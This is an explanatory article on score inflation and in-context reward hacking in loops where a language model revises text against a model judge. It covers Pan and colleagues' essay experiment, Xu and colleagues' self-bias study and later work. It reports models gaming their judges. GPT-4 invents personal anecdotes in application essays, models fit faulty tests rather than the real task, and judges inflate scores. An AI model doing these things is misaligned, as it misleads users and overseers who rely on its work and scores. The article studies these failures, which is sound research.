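# Score inflation when language models revise their work against model judges

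## How a model revises its work against a model judge

Score inflation is a rise in the scores a language model gives a text, over several rounds of revision, that exceeds any improvement in the text. It can arise in a common setup where one language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes a draft, another model or a second copy of the same one scores the draft and comments on it, and the first model revises it in response. The text often improves, but in some of these loops the scores rise while human readers see no improvement, or see the text getting worse. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) reported such a case with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

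The *judge* is an ordinary language model prompted to assess a response. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the judge to act as an expert evaluator and write out its reasoning before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other prompts have the judge choose the better of two responses, or supply a correct answer for comparison. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer format in which the judge answers yes or no for each item in a list of specific criteria, called a rubric. A judge is *reference-free* if it has no correct answer to consult, which is usually the case for essays and web pages.

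Much of the early confidence in model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure was measured on chatbot answers that nobody had revised to please the judge, so it does not guarantee similar agreement on text revised over several rounds of the judge's own advice. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "verifier" for checkers whose verdicts come with a guarantee of soundness, which model judges lack.

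### The loop, step by step

Chen and colleagues trace the basic cycle of generating, criticising and revising to two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. The early experiments on score inflation follow Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, which uses one model with three prompts. The first prompt asks for an output. A feedback prompt gives the model that output and asks for criticism, and a refinement prompt gives it both and asks for a better version. The new version goes back to the feedback prompt and the cycle repeats, with the earlier drafts and criticisms still in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues reported gains on a wide range of tasks. The model is never retrained, so any improvement has to come from the text in the prompt.

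The *author model* writes and revises the text. A *round* is one judgment followed by one revision, and *round zero* is the text before any revision. Developers use different names for this procedure. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommends it when the criteria are clear and revision adds value. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) uses the terms "writer" and "critic" and treats the procedure as standard practice.

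Pan and colleagues print a complete run with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. It starts with a student's essay about a choral speaking team that didn't turn up for practice. The judge gave the essay 5 for style and 6 for depth, and its feedback was to add more reflection on leadership and more vivid detail. The author model reworded the essay, and the marks went up. In the next revision, it strengthened a few phrases in the opening ("howled loudly" became "howled relentlessly") and added two sentences at the end about how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership style. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. The author model then returned the same essay, word for word, and the judge cut its mark for detail from 9 to 7. This is a single run, and the models were set to sample words with some randomness, but it shows that scores can change when the text changes little or not at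 all.

### Choices in the design of a loop

The builder of a revision loop has to decide whether to use the same model as author and judge. Pan and colleagues did, running two instances with different instructions and telling neither that the other was a model. The obvious risk is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that neither role notices, however many rounds the loop runs. An engineer at Anthropic, writing in March 2026 about loops that design web pages and build software, found that agents "reliably skew positive when grading their own work". Using a separate agent as judge did not fix this by itself, because that agent was also a language model and was still lenient towards model-written work. But tuning a separate judge to be sceptical was much easier than making the author model critical of its own work.

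Researchers also choose how much of the history to show each role. Pan and colleagues showed the author model and the judge either one or three previous rounds each. They ran all four combinations on 23 essays, which gave 92 runs for each of the two models they tested. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a study of translation, constrained writing and mathematics, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed their models only the latest output or feedback.

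Some current products give the judge no history. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for an Anthropic product, describe a grader that runs on the same model as the writer but starts afresh each round, with only the rubric and the finished document. In their example, a business brief on fast charging for electric cars, the grader passed five of the seven required topics on the first draft, six on the second and all seven on the third. On the second draft, it rejected a company's press release as a source because the rubric required the annual or quarterly report. The criteria are deliberately more concrete than usual. Nowicki and Bhat warn that with a vague rubric, the grader tends to approve everything and the revision loop never runs.

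The *in-loop judge* is the judge whose comments and scores drive the revisions. A *fresh judge* is the same model, shown one text with no history of the loop. In the Anthropic product, the in-loop judge is also a fresh judge.

Revision loops also differ in which revisions they keep. Pan and colleagues kept every one, so a bad revision became the starting point for the next. In the loop that Xu and colleagues ran, a revision replaced the previous text only if the model itself scored it higher. This rule is safer if the judge is accurate, but with an inaccurate judge the score can only go up even if the text gets worse, and a version that was overrated by chance can survive. Keeping every revision can also leave a worse text at the end of a run. The Anthropic engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

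Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds. Pan and colleagues use five, and Xu and colleagues use ten. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the product just described stops when the grader passes the work or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, which is three by default and can be set as high as twenty. Other designs base the decision on how much the text changes. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and rewrites proposals for telescope time, stops when the new version is nearly the same as the old (a similarity above 0.90, where 1 is the maximum) and the score has also changed by less than one point.

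None of these rules measures whether another round would improve the text, which is what the user cares about. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) expresses this as the sign of Qₜ₊₁ − Qₜ, where Qₜ is the share of outputs that are actually valid after round t. The checker's approval rate can keep rising after Q has begun to fall, and a loop that stops on approval will then continue past its best version.

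### When a score counts as inflated

Measuring score inflation requires an *independent measure* of quality, one that the loop never optimises, such as blind human ratings, an answer key, or a program that checks the output. Score inflation is the rise in the judge's score since round zero minus the rise in the independent measure over the same rounds. If the judge's score rises from 6 to 9 and human ratings rise from 5 to 6, the inflation is two points, even though the text improved.

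The subtraction makes sense only if both measures use comparable units. Pan and colleagues gave their human raters and their models the same rubric and ten-point scale. In Xu and colleagues' translation work, the models scored translations from 0 down to −25, deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. For most of the comparison, the independent measure was BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference version. Xu and colleagues had to remap BLEURT's values to match the distribution of human scores before subtracting.

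Many researchers call the same phenomenon *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal definition. Take a true reward and a proxy, the imperfect stand-in that a system actually optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two available ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

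J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the expected proxy reward and J₂ the expected true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for the attic. By the proxy, cleaning the attic (1 point) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0). By the owner's real wishes it loses, 1 to 2. In a revision loop the judge's score is the proxy, and the corresponding case is a pair of drafts where the judge prefers the later and good readers prefer the earlier.

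That definition requires an actual reversal, so two drafts do not make the pair hackable if the score rises between them while quality stays level. Pan and colleagues use the term more loosely, to cover stagnant as well as falling quality. They call the result *in-context* reward hacking because it happens within the model's prompt, with no change to its weights. The looser sense suits revision loops better, because five rounds of rewriting for no gain is a failure for the user even if nothing got worse.

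Inflation is also different from plain generosity. Suppose a judge always scores two points too high, so a draft worth 5 gets 7 and a revision worth 6 gets 8. Anyone who reads the 8 as a true 8 will be misled, but the error need not harm the revision loop, because the revision still scores higher than the draft and the one-point improvement is correct. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the point formally. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every output correctly, and picking the highest-scored of many candidates cannot systematically lower true quality. Wahi therefore suggests reporting the gap between proxy and true reward after subtracting the initial gap.

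Even a constant bias can affect revision. If a judge scores two points too high, a loop told to stop at 8 will stop at a true 6. The bias must also shrink near the top of the scale, since a judge can't score a text worth 9 out of 10 two points too high. But subtracting the initial bias from the final bias matters a good deal in practice, as a small check by Xu and colleagues shows. One graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba before revision and again after ten rounds. On a 25-point scale, GPT-3.5 overrated its own translations by 19.6 points before revision and 21.9 after, while the stronger GPT-4 overrated its own by 8.06 and 14.6. GPT-3.5 was still far more biased at the end, but its bias had grown by only 2.3 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4. Some of that difference is probably due to the scale, since GPT-3.5 started so close to the maximum bias that it had little room to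 get worse.

The same distinction affects how a team should read its own records. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for deploying language models in high-stakes fields, has teams log the gap between judge and human scores at each iteration, and keeps human reviewers on any dimension where the gap is large. A judge with a large but constant offset would fail that test even though the offset is harmless. Teams also log how far each score has moved since the previous iteration, which would let them see that the offset is constant.

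### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose the in-loop judge, a fresh judge and human readers all score the text at every round. Let I, F and H be the changes in their respective scores since round zero. Then

I − H = (I − F) + (F − H).

This holds because F cancels, and it is useful because each bracket isolates a different source of inflation. I − F compares the same model's scores for the same text with and without the history of the loop, so it measures the inflation that comes from what the judge has seen. F − H compares a model's scores with those of human readers, when all of them have seen only that one text. It measures the inflation that comes from the text itself, which has changed in ways the model rates more highly than people do. Pan and colleagues collected all three kinds of score and made sure that no human rater saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

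Suppose that over five rounds the in-loop judge's score rises from 6 to 9, the fresh judge's rises from 6 to 7, and the human average stays at 5. Then I = 3, F = 1 and H = 0, so there are three points of inflation, two from history and one from the text. Both judges also scored the text one point higher than the humans did at round zero, but that point isn't counted because I, F and H measure changes in score. A developer who rescored the final text with a fresh judge would remove the two points from history but not the one from the text.

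The two parts, I − F and F − H, can have opposite signs, so a total near zero does not prove that both are small. If the loop keeps only higher-scored drafts, lucky scores will also raise I − F, because a fresh judge scoring the same text is unlikely to repeat the luck. If the in-loop judge starts afresh each round and every revision is kept, I − F should be zero apart from noise, so lasting inflation can come only from the text. F − H does not show why the model scores the text higher than people do. The model may favour its own output over equally good work by others, which is known as *self-preference*, or it may share a blind spot with the author model. A *held-out judge*, a different model that scores the texts but has no influence on the revisions, can help distinguish these explanations.

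There are four competing views of the gap. The first is that the loop itself inflates the scores, because an author model and a judge with a common history come to misread the rubric in the same way. The second is that the gap comes from self-bias, the average amount by which a model overrates its own output, which grows with each round. The third, contrary to the first two, is that revision against a model judge works, bringing real improvement when the judge's feedback is accurate enough. The fourth is that noisy judging and needless rewriting explain the gap, without any exploitation of the judge.

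## The view that the loop itself inflates scores

If the loop itself inflates scores, a model should give the same essay a higher score inside the loop than outside it. Pan and colleagues tested this directly in July 2024, with human ratings for comparison, and their experiment is still the best evidence for the view.

Another 2024 paper, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, also uses the term in-context reward hacking, but for a different problem. They describe a model that revises tweets to attract more engagement, as measured with simulated humans, and the tweets also become more toxic. The toxicity is a side effect, and engagement, the loop's goal, may really improve. In the essay experiment, the only goal is a good essay by a stated rubric, and the danger is that the judge's score stops tracking that goal.

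### How the essay experiment worked

The 23 application essays came from a public collection gathered in 2019, so students almost certainly wrote them without a language model. Pan and colleagues removed passages about particular colleges and anything that could identify the writer. They chose personal essays because people disagree about what makes a good one, because there is nearly always something to improve, and because employers and universities have begun using AI to assess applicants.

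The rubric described what earned a low, middling or high mark under each of four headings: conventions (grammar and punctuation), style, depth of reflection, and detail. Under depth, for example, superficial generalisations earned a 4 to 6, and reflection that showed deepening insight earned a 9 or 10. The author model could see the rubric too, and the judge also had two marked sample essays, one good and one poor, to calibrate its scoring. The judge and the humans gave a mark for each heading and an overall score.

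GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 played both in another. With four history settings, 23 essays and five rounds, each model produced 460 revised essays. Pan and colleagues hired 23 freelancers through Upwork, and three of them rated each essay. All the freelancers were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught the humanities, and all first did a trial round on essays already known to be good or bad. Each rater saw only one essay from any run, so none could reward an essay for improving on the previous version.

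The prompts required the judge to suggest improvements even if the essay was already good, and required the author model to make real edits instead of copying the essay out again. Every round therefore called for changes, even when the essay needed none.

### What happened to the scores

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the unrevised student essays about the same scores. Over the following rounds, the in-loop judge's score rose well above the human score and then levelled off. The human score fell in the last round.

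The fresh judge, which read the same revised essays one at a time, gave marks close to the humans' marks. In the notation of the previous section, I − F was large and F − H was small. This is the most important result in the experiment. The fresh judge was the same model with the same rubric, so the revised essays can't by themselves account for the in-loop judge's higher marks. The in-loop judge also had the conversation, and most of the inflation must depend on it. Wahi distinguishes systems that adapt to a fixed evaluator from systems in which the evaluator changes too. The essay loop falls between the two, because the judge's weights never changed but its prompt did, and its marks changed with the prompt.

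These are averages, so a judge that gave nearly every essay a 7 would also stay close to a flat human average, even if it were bad at telling essays apart. The fresh judge's agreement with the humans is therefore better evidence about the in-loop judge than about the fresh judge's accuracy. It shows that the large improvement appeared in the model's scores only when the model had the history.

Inflation can also come from the text itself. Wahi reports a production system in which an altered prompt came to include the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of outputs that passed the judge's check on their reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A fresh copy of that judge would presumably have passed these outputs too, because the wording caused the inflation. The inflation in the GPT-3.5 essays mostly did not come from the text.

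The late fall in the human score may have happened because the author model had to edit every essay five times, whether or not it needed editing. Even a careful human editor might do some damage under that rule. A revision-only control, in which the author model revises without feedback from a judge, would help to settle this, but the experiment did not include one. The fall shows that the essays got worse, but not that revising to raise the judge's score was the cause.

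#### Marks for separate parts of the rubric

For GPT-3.5, the humans and the in-loop judge agreed strongly only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both sets of scores kept rising as the rounds went on. For style, depth and detail, the human scores either stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds, while the judge's scores kept rising. This is roughly what one would expect if the judge is reliable where there is a right answer. A missing comma is easy to identify, and fixing it rarely makes the essay worse in some other way.

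*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model-based essay scoring, found that when a judge marks separate qualities in one response, its overall impression influences all the marks. Asking for each mark separately halved this effect, known as halo. The judge in the essay experiment gave all its marks together, so cleaner grammar could have raised its marks for depth and style as well. But halo can't explain the main result, because the fresh judge also gave its marks together, on the same cleaned-up essays, and those marks did not show the same rise.

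#### The GPT-4 results

GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Its in-loop scores were higher than the human ones in the middle of the run, but the gap narrowed as the human scores rose in later rounds. So the human raters thought GPT-4's revisions improved the essays, and the judge mostly raised its scores sooner than they did. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to inflation. This is a reasonable guess but little more, since it rests on two models. The ceiling of the scale could also explain the narrowing. Once a judge gives nearly full marks, its score can hardly rise further, so any later rise in the human score narrows the gap, however poor the judge is.

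### Why a shared history might matter

Pan and colleagues explain the inflation in two ways. First, as the conversation gets longer, the instructions that distinguish the judge from the author model make up a smaller part of each prompt, and the two come to misread the rubric in the same way. Second, the judge and the author are the same model, so they rely on the same shortcuts. Revision then drifts towards what Pan and colleagues call a "shared adversarial example", a bad essay that both roles take to be good.

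The fresh judge's scores are some evidence against the idea of shared shortcuts. The fresh judge was also the same model, so if an essay's wording alone fooled the author model and the judge, it should have fooled the fresh judge too, and on average it didn't. The idea could still be right, but only if the essay and its history together fool the judge.

The four history settings tested whether sharing mattered. With GPT-3.5 the results were:

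| | Judge saw one past round | Judge saw three past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Author model saw one** | Clear gap between judge and humans | No statistically significant gap |
| **Author model saw three** | No statistically significant gap | Larger gap |

Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the context matters more than its length, though a longer shared context makes the inflation worse. There was a gap when both roles saw one round, but it became statistically undetectable when just one of them saw two more rounds.

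The table is also evidence against at least the simple form of the idea that the roles blur. When the prompt includes only one past round, it soon stops growing, so the instructions that separate the two roles stop shrinking as a share of it. The gap still appeared in that setting.

The judge sees its own instructions, its own record of past rounds and the new essay, but not the author model's prompt. A longer history in the author model's prompt can therefore affect the judge's score only through the essays the author model writes. The fresh judge read those essays too and did not rate them especially highly. So if the pattern in the table is real, the author model must be writing essays that look good specifically to a reader who knows the same history.

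A judge that gives credit for following its advice would produce this pattern. If both roles can see the last three sets of comments, the author model can address all of them and the judge can reward each change. If the author model sees only the latest set while the judge sees three, the judge will find some of its older advice missing from the revision. If the author model sees three sets and the judge only one, the judge can't credit much of what the author model did in response to the older comments. Shared histories would then produce more inflation than unequal ones, and three shared rounds would produce more than one. Human raters and a fresh judge would not have seen the advice, so they would have no reason to reward following it. Pan and colleagues don't propose this mechanism, and their data can't confirm it, but it fits the whole table and doesn't require both roles to misread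 the rubric in the same way.

Simple anchoring, where a judge's new score is pulled towards an old one, would not produce the rise, because the early scores in a revision loop are usually the low ones and should hold later scores down. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that seven of eight models marked an unchanged text lower when the prompt labelled it a revision and included a low earlier score.

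### Two runs in detail

Pan and colleagues print one complete run for each model. In each run, both roles can see three past rounds. The GPT-3.5 run uses the essay about the choral speaking team. These are the judge's marks, with a simple total out of 50. The judge also marked originality, which is not one of the rubric's four headings.

| Essay | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Conventions | Total |
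|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| First revision | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 38 |
| Second revision | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 43 |
| Third revision (text unchanged) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 |
| Fourth revision | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 43 |
| Fifth revision | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 |

The judge's comments show how it took three points off an unchanged essay. It only praised the second revision, although its instructions required suggestions. The author model had nothing to act on, so it returned the essay unchanged, even though its instructions told it not to. The judge then repeated its paragraph of praise word for word, added two requests for improvement, and lowered its marks for depth and detail.

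The lower marks may have come from randomness in the model's sampling. The judge also had one more round of history in its context the second time, which may have lowered them. A single run can't separate these causes, but neither depends on the quality of the essay.

After the second revision the total goes 43, 40, 43, 40. Each change is three points, the same as the change on the identical text, so the last three rounds show no sign that the judge was responding to better or worse writing. Three points of noise can't explain the jump from 29 to 38, but that jump happened at the first revision, when there was only one past round to see. The four history settings were still the same procedure at that stage, so most of the rise in this run came before the length of the history could make any difference.

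Models much newer than GPT-3.5 also sometimes resubmit work unchanged and give the same work different marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), such models wrote and revised whole projects, with code, data and a short paper. In 35 of 294 revision rounds, the writer resubmitted its project without changing any files. In the third round, 51% of the score changes were smaller than the differences between marks that the same grader gave to the same submission.

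The choral speaking essay contains what looks like a misreading of the rubric. After the third revision, the judge's feedback included a request for specifics about how the leader had inspired the team. The fourth revision cut the closing joke about the team reaching the top three and added two sentences about a more empathetic and inclusive philosophy of leadership, but it gave no specifics. The mark for detail still rose from 7 to 8, and depth from 8 to 9. Under the rubric, superficial generalisations belong in the 4-to-6 band for depth, and a strict human marker would probably have put these sentences there. The author model wrote them in response to the criticism and the judge credited them as an answer, which is the kind of shared error that Pan and colleagues have in mind. The judge was inconsistent, though. One round later, after another general sentence about personal growth, it took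 the points away and repeated the request for specifics.

The author model could not have supplied those specifics without inventing them, because its only information about the team came from the essay. In the other printed run, GPT-4 did invent details. The student's essay was a short piece of general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal examples. The second revision described a lonely semester at college and finding a line from Seneca, the Stoic philosopher. The third added a best friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer with advice about dancing in the rain. The judge's total rose from 32 to a perfect 50 in three revisions, then dropped to 49 and stayed there.

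Invented biography is a serious fault in a college application essay, which is supposed to be about the applicant. The judge had the earlier drafts and could see that the story was new, but it singled out "the addition of a personal anecdote" for praise and did the same for Lisa a round later. Human raters each saw only one version, so they could not know that the author model had invented the story. The rubric also rewards vivid detail and has no criterion for truth. Some of the rise in human scores for GPT-4 may therefore reflect essays that fit the rubric better but serve the student less well. Using the same rubric for the humans and the judge makes their scores comparable, but both sets of scores miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

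These comments also fit the idea that the judge rewards essays for following its advice. It recommended anecdotes, then praised the revision for adding them. In the GPT-3.5 run, it recommended deeper reflection after the first revision, then praised the second for including some and raised the mark for depth. A judge that hadn't seen the earlier feedback would have seen only two rather general sentences at the end of an essay.

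### Small numbers, and one model in both roles

Each cell in the table of history settings is based on 23 runs, which is enough to detect a large gap between the judge's score and the human score but not to rule out a modest one. Suppose the gap varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an assumed but plausible figure on a ten-point scale. The standard error of the average gap is then 1.5/√23, or about 0.31, and a true gap of half a point would fail to reach significance at the usual 5% level about two times in three. So there could easily be some inflation in the two cells without a significant gap.

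A significant gap in one cell and a non-significant gap in another also doesn't prove that the cells differ. That takes a direct comparison. Write g₁₃ for the gap when the author model sees one past round and the judge sees three, and likewise for the other settings. The claim that sharing matters is a claim that

D = (g₁₁ + g₃₃) − (g₁₃ + g₃₁)

is greater than zero. Because all four settings start from the same 23 essays, D can be worked out for each essay and then averaged, which removes some of the variation between essays. Pan and colleagues instead report significance one setting at a time, and they draw the conclusion about sharing from GPT-3.5 alone. They describe some of their own results on context length and model size as "counterintuitive". The reliability of the human ratings adds further uncertainty, which a later section takes up.

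The result from the fresh judge is better supported. It doesn't depend on comparing small cells with one another, and one could reject everything Pan and colleagues propose about the mechanism, including shared context, and still accept that GPT-3.5 marked essays higher when it was given the history of the loop.

Some later writing overstates the less secure finding. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide for engineers, states as fact that reward hacking arises spontaneously when the generator and the judge share context, and recommends separating the two. This is a sensible and easy precaution, but it could mean either removing the history from the judge's prompt or using different models for the two roles. The essay experiment supports only the first, because Pan and colleagues always used the same model for both.

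Newer models can still fall into in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code written over several turns, planted errors in the test cases used as feedback. In a considerable number of cases, even the latest models tested changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests instead of the real task. The feedback came from tests, so the study leaves open whether a current model judge would raise its scores because of a shared history.

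Alexander tested seven models from five developers, using each as both writer and grader in all 49 possible pairs, with three runs per pair. On average, a model marked its own final project about 9 percentage points above the average of the other six graders, although part of that difference reflects how leniently each model graded overall. But the graders started afresh every round and saw only the current project, the rubric and a report on whether the code ran, so the history of the loop could not raise their marks.

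Neither experiment puts two different models in a loop with a shared history, which would separate the two explanations. If inflation comes from two copies of one model misreading the rubric in the same way, replacing the judge with a model from another developer should remove most of it, even if the new judge sees the full history. If inflation comes from a judge giving higher scores to revisions because they follow its advice, the new judge should inflate scores about as much as the old one, and only hiding the history would reduce the inflation.

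## The view that self-bias grows with each round

In the essay experiment, most of the inflation disappeared when the judge had no history to read. A month later, in August 2024, Xu and colleagues reported that scores rose even with a judge that never saw any history. They attribute this to self-bias. In their account, a model starts out overrating its own work and then revises it using its own mistaken feedback, which moves the text towards whatever the model overrates and increases the bias.

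### Two measures of self-bias

The first of their two statistics is the average amount of overrating:

Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here n is the number of outputs, θᵢ is the true quality of output i, and θ̂ᵢ is the score the model gives it. E[θ̂ᵢ] is the expected score, the average the model would give if it judged the same output many times. A positive bias means the model overrates its own work. Score inflation is the rise in bias since round zero.

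A bias of zero can hide lopsided errors, for example when a model is slightly harsh on most outputs and very generous to a few. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this. Write xᵢ for the model's score minus the true quality of output i. Then

dSkew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

Both sums run over all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself. γ is the point around which the errors should be symmetrical, here zero. The result is 0 if overrating and underrating mirror each other exactly, and 1 if the model is always wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

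Suppose a model scores four translations and is one point too harsh on three of them and three points too generous on the fourth. The differences are −1, −1, −1 and 3, so the bias is 0. Over the 16 pairs, the top sum is 24 and the bottom sum is 36, so the distance skewness is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33. Now suppose the model revises all four translations without improving any, but raises each score by four points. The differences become 3, 3, 3 and 7, and the bias is 4. The top sum is still 24, but the bottom sum rises to 128, so the distance skewness rises to 0.81.

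The errors are spread around their average in the same way in both cases, so the whole rise in skewness comes from the upward shift. Xu and colleagues present the two statistics as complementary, but once a model overrates nearly everything, distance skewness adds little information beyond the bias. It also does not distinguish overrating from underrating. For Gemini's translations from Javanese, it fell in the early rounds and rose later, because Gemini began by underrating its work and ended by overrating it.

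### The loop and its three tasks

The loop is the one outlined earlier. It runs for up to ten rounds, carries forward only the latest output or feedback, and keeps a revision only if the model itself scored it higher.

| Task | Test items | Model's own score | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo | 100 sentences per language | 0 to −25, according to the errors it lists | BLEURT, converted to the same scale |
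| Writing a text that contains about 30 given concepts | 100 lists of concepts | 1 if it finds nothing missing, otherwise 0 | A program that searches for each word |
| Mathematics problems | 100 problems | 1 if it accepts the solution, otherwise 0 | The answer key |

Six models did the translation task: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini, and the open models LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The results for the other two tasks cover only the first three.

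Xu and colleagues chose languages with relatively little training text because strong models already translated the major languages so well that revision had little left to fix. Translations in these languages are also unusually hard for a model to judge. A model that misreads a Yoruba sentence when translating it will probably misread it again when checking the translation.

In the translation task, the model lists errors with their type and severity, and a program calculates a score from the list. A model could therefore raise its score by writing its error lists in a format that the program can't read. A hand check of 1,200 lists largely rules this out, since at least 93% of each model's lists had the right format in both the first and the fifth round.

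The conversion of BLEURT scores to the human scale is a weaker point. Xu and colleagues fitted it on 28,125 translations that had both scores, matching each BLEURT percentile to the same percentile of the human scores. This preserves the ranking of translations, but the measured size of the bias depends on whether a conversion fitted on other translations suits the ones in the study.

### What happened over ten rounds

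All six models overrated their own translations, and this bias grew over successive rounds. The bias was higher for GPT-3.5 and the open models than for GPT-4 and Gemini. But GPT-4 and Gemini also gave their own translations increasingly high scores with no matching improvement in BLEURT scores.

The pattern was the same in the graduate student's check of 50 Yoruba sentences, mentioned earlier:

| Model | Student's average, before and after ten rounds | Model's own average, before and after | Bias, before and after |
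|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 | 8.06, 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 | 19.6, 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 | 9.62, 17.6 |

The row for Gemini wrongly lists a starting bias of 9.62. Its two starting averages imply 8.38, so Gemini's bias probably grew by about nine points instead of eight.

After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, while the student still deducted the equivalent of three or more major errors per sentence. Since no score can be higher than 0, a model that ends near 0 has a final bias almost equal to the points its translations should lose. The models' own final scores are less than a point apart, so GPT-4 has the lowest final bias mainly because its translations were the best. How much each model's bias grew depends mostly on how critical the model was at the start. Gemini found the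 most fault with its first drafts, so its scores had the most room to rise.

All the annotation for the paper took six hours, so the student can have spent little more than a minute on each of the 300 translations. Even so, an error of a point or two in the human averages would not change the result for GPT-4 or Gemini, whose own scores rose by more than six points. The growth of 2.3 points for GPT-3.5 is less certain.

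#### The diabetic mice

One of the Yoruba sentences quotes a scientist whose four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the animal wrong, turns the animals' age into their number, and reverses the medical result. The human score and GPT-4's own score for this translation were both −11, so GPT-4 showed no bias here.

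The first revision changed "without diabetes" to "healthy". The human score fell to −12 and GPT-4's rose to −10. The second revision changed "healthy" to "non-diabetic", which restored the meaning of the first version, and the human score returned to −11. GPT-4 found no errors and gave it 0. The two revisions also changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but they left all three mistakes in place.

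GPT-4 had scored these mistakes correctly two rounds earlier and had no history that could have misled it, so the perfect score looks like a lapse in checking. Because 0 is the highest possible score, no later revision can beat it under the acceptance rule, and the four rats stay in the translation.

#### Missing words and wrong answers

The texts in the writing task did improve. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every concept rose from about 2% at first to about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's own estimate rose much faster, and its bias rose sharply at about that point. About 40% of GPT-4's first texts contained every concept, and its bias was higher than the others' in the early rounds. Xu and colleagues explain that a model easily detects when many concepts are missing but has difficulty finding the last few.

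Bias may grow even if a model doesn't favor its own work, because revision removes the errors that the judge can detect and leaves the ones it can't. As the loop removes more of the detectable errors, undetectable ones make up a larger share of those that remain, and the judge's score approaches the maximum whether or not the text is close to error-free.

Part of the bias in this task may also come from inconsistent rules. The program checks for exact words, and the instruction to the writer requires them, but the feedback prompt asks only for missing concepts. A text that GPT-4 wrote for this task has "removing" and "serving" where the list has "remove" and "serve". A judge could reasonably accept both, but the program would count both as missing.

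Bias also grew on the mathematics problems. In a variant, Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with a vote. The model solved each problem ten more times, and the most common answer replaced the current one if they differed. The score was 1 when the two agreed. Bias grew here too, as expected, because once the most common answer is in place, the next vote will usually agree with it. The score therefore moves towards 1 even on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake. These repeated mistakes can increase bias even if the model does not favour its own writing.

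### Better English, same mistakes

Revision did make the translations read better. Xu and colleagues scored the Yoruba translations with UniEval, an automatic metric that rates separate qualities of a text, and found that fluency and understandability rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. An example from their prompts shows how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. GPT-4 translated one sentence as "He locked the WiFi door, he said", marked that as a critical mistranslation, and changed it to "He secured the WiFi connection, he said." A model could make this change without knowing any Yoruba, because "WiFi door" already looks wrong in English.

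Human readers have since found a similar split with newer models. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had professional translators assess literary translations in seven language pairs. When GPT-5.2 was simply told to improve its own translations, its rating for style and terminology rose by 6.5 points and its rating for accuracy fell by 1.2. Accuracy improved for only one of the four models assessed. Overall ratings rose for all four, however, so the polish had some value to readers of literary prose. Tan and colleagues did not track how the models rated their own revisions, so they did not test whether self-bias grows.

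Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model overrates text in its own style. They produced 100 translations from Yoruba with a separate translation system, Madlad400-10b, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rewrite them in their own styles, without asking for improvements. Before the rewriting, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations lower than BLEURT did. Afterwards, all three models showed more bias, mainly because BLEURT scores fell while the models rated the rewritten versions as improvements.

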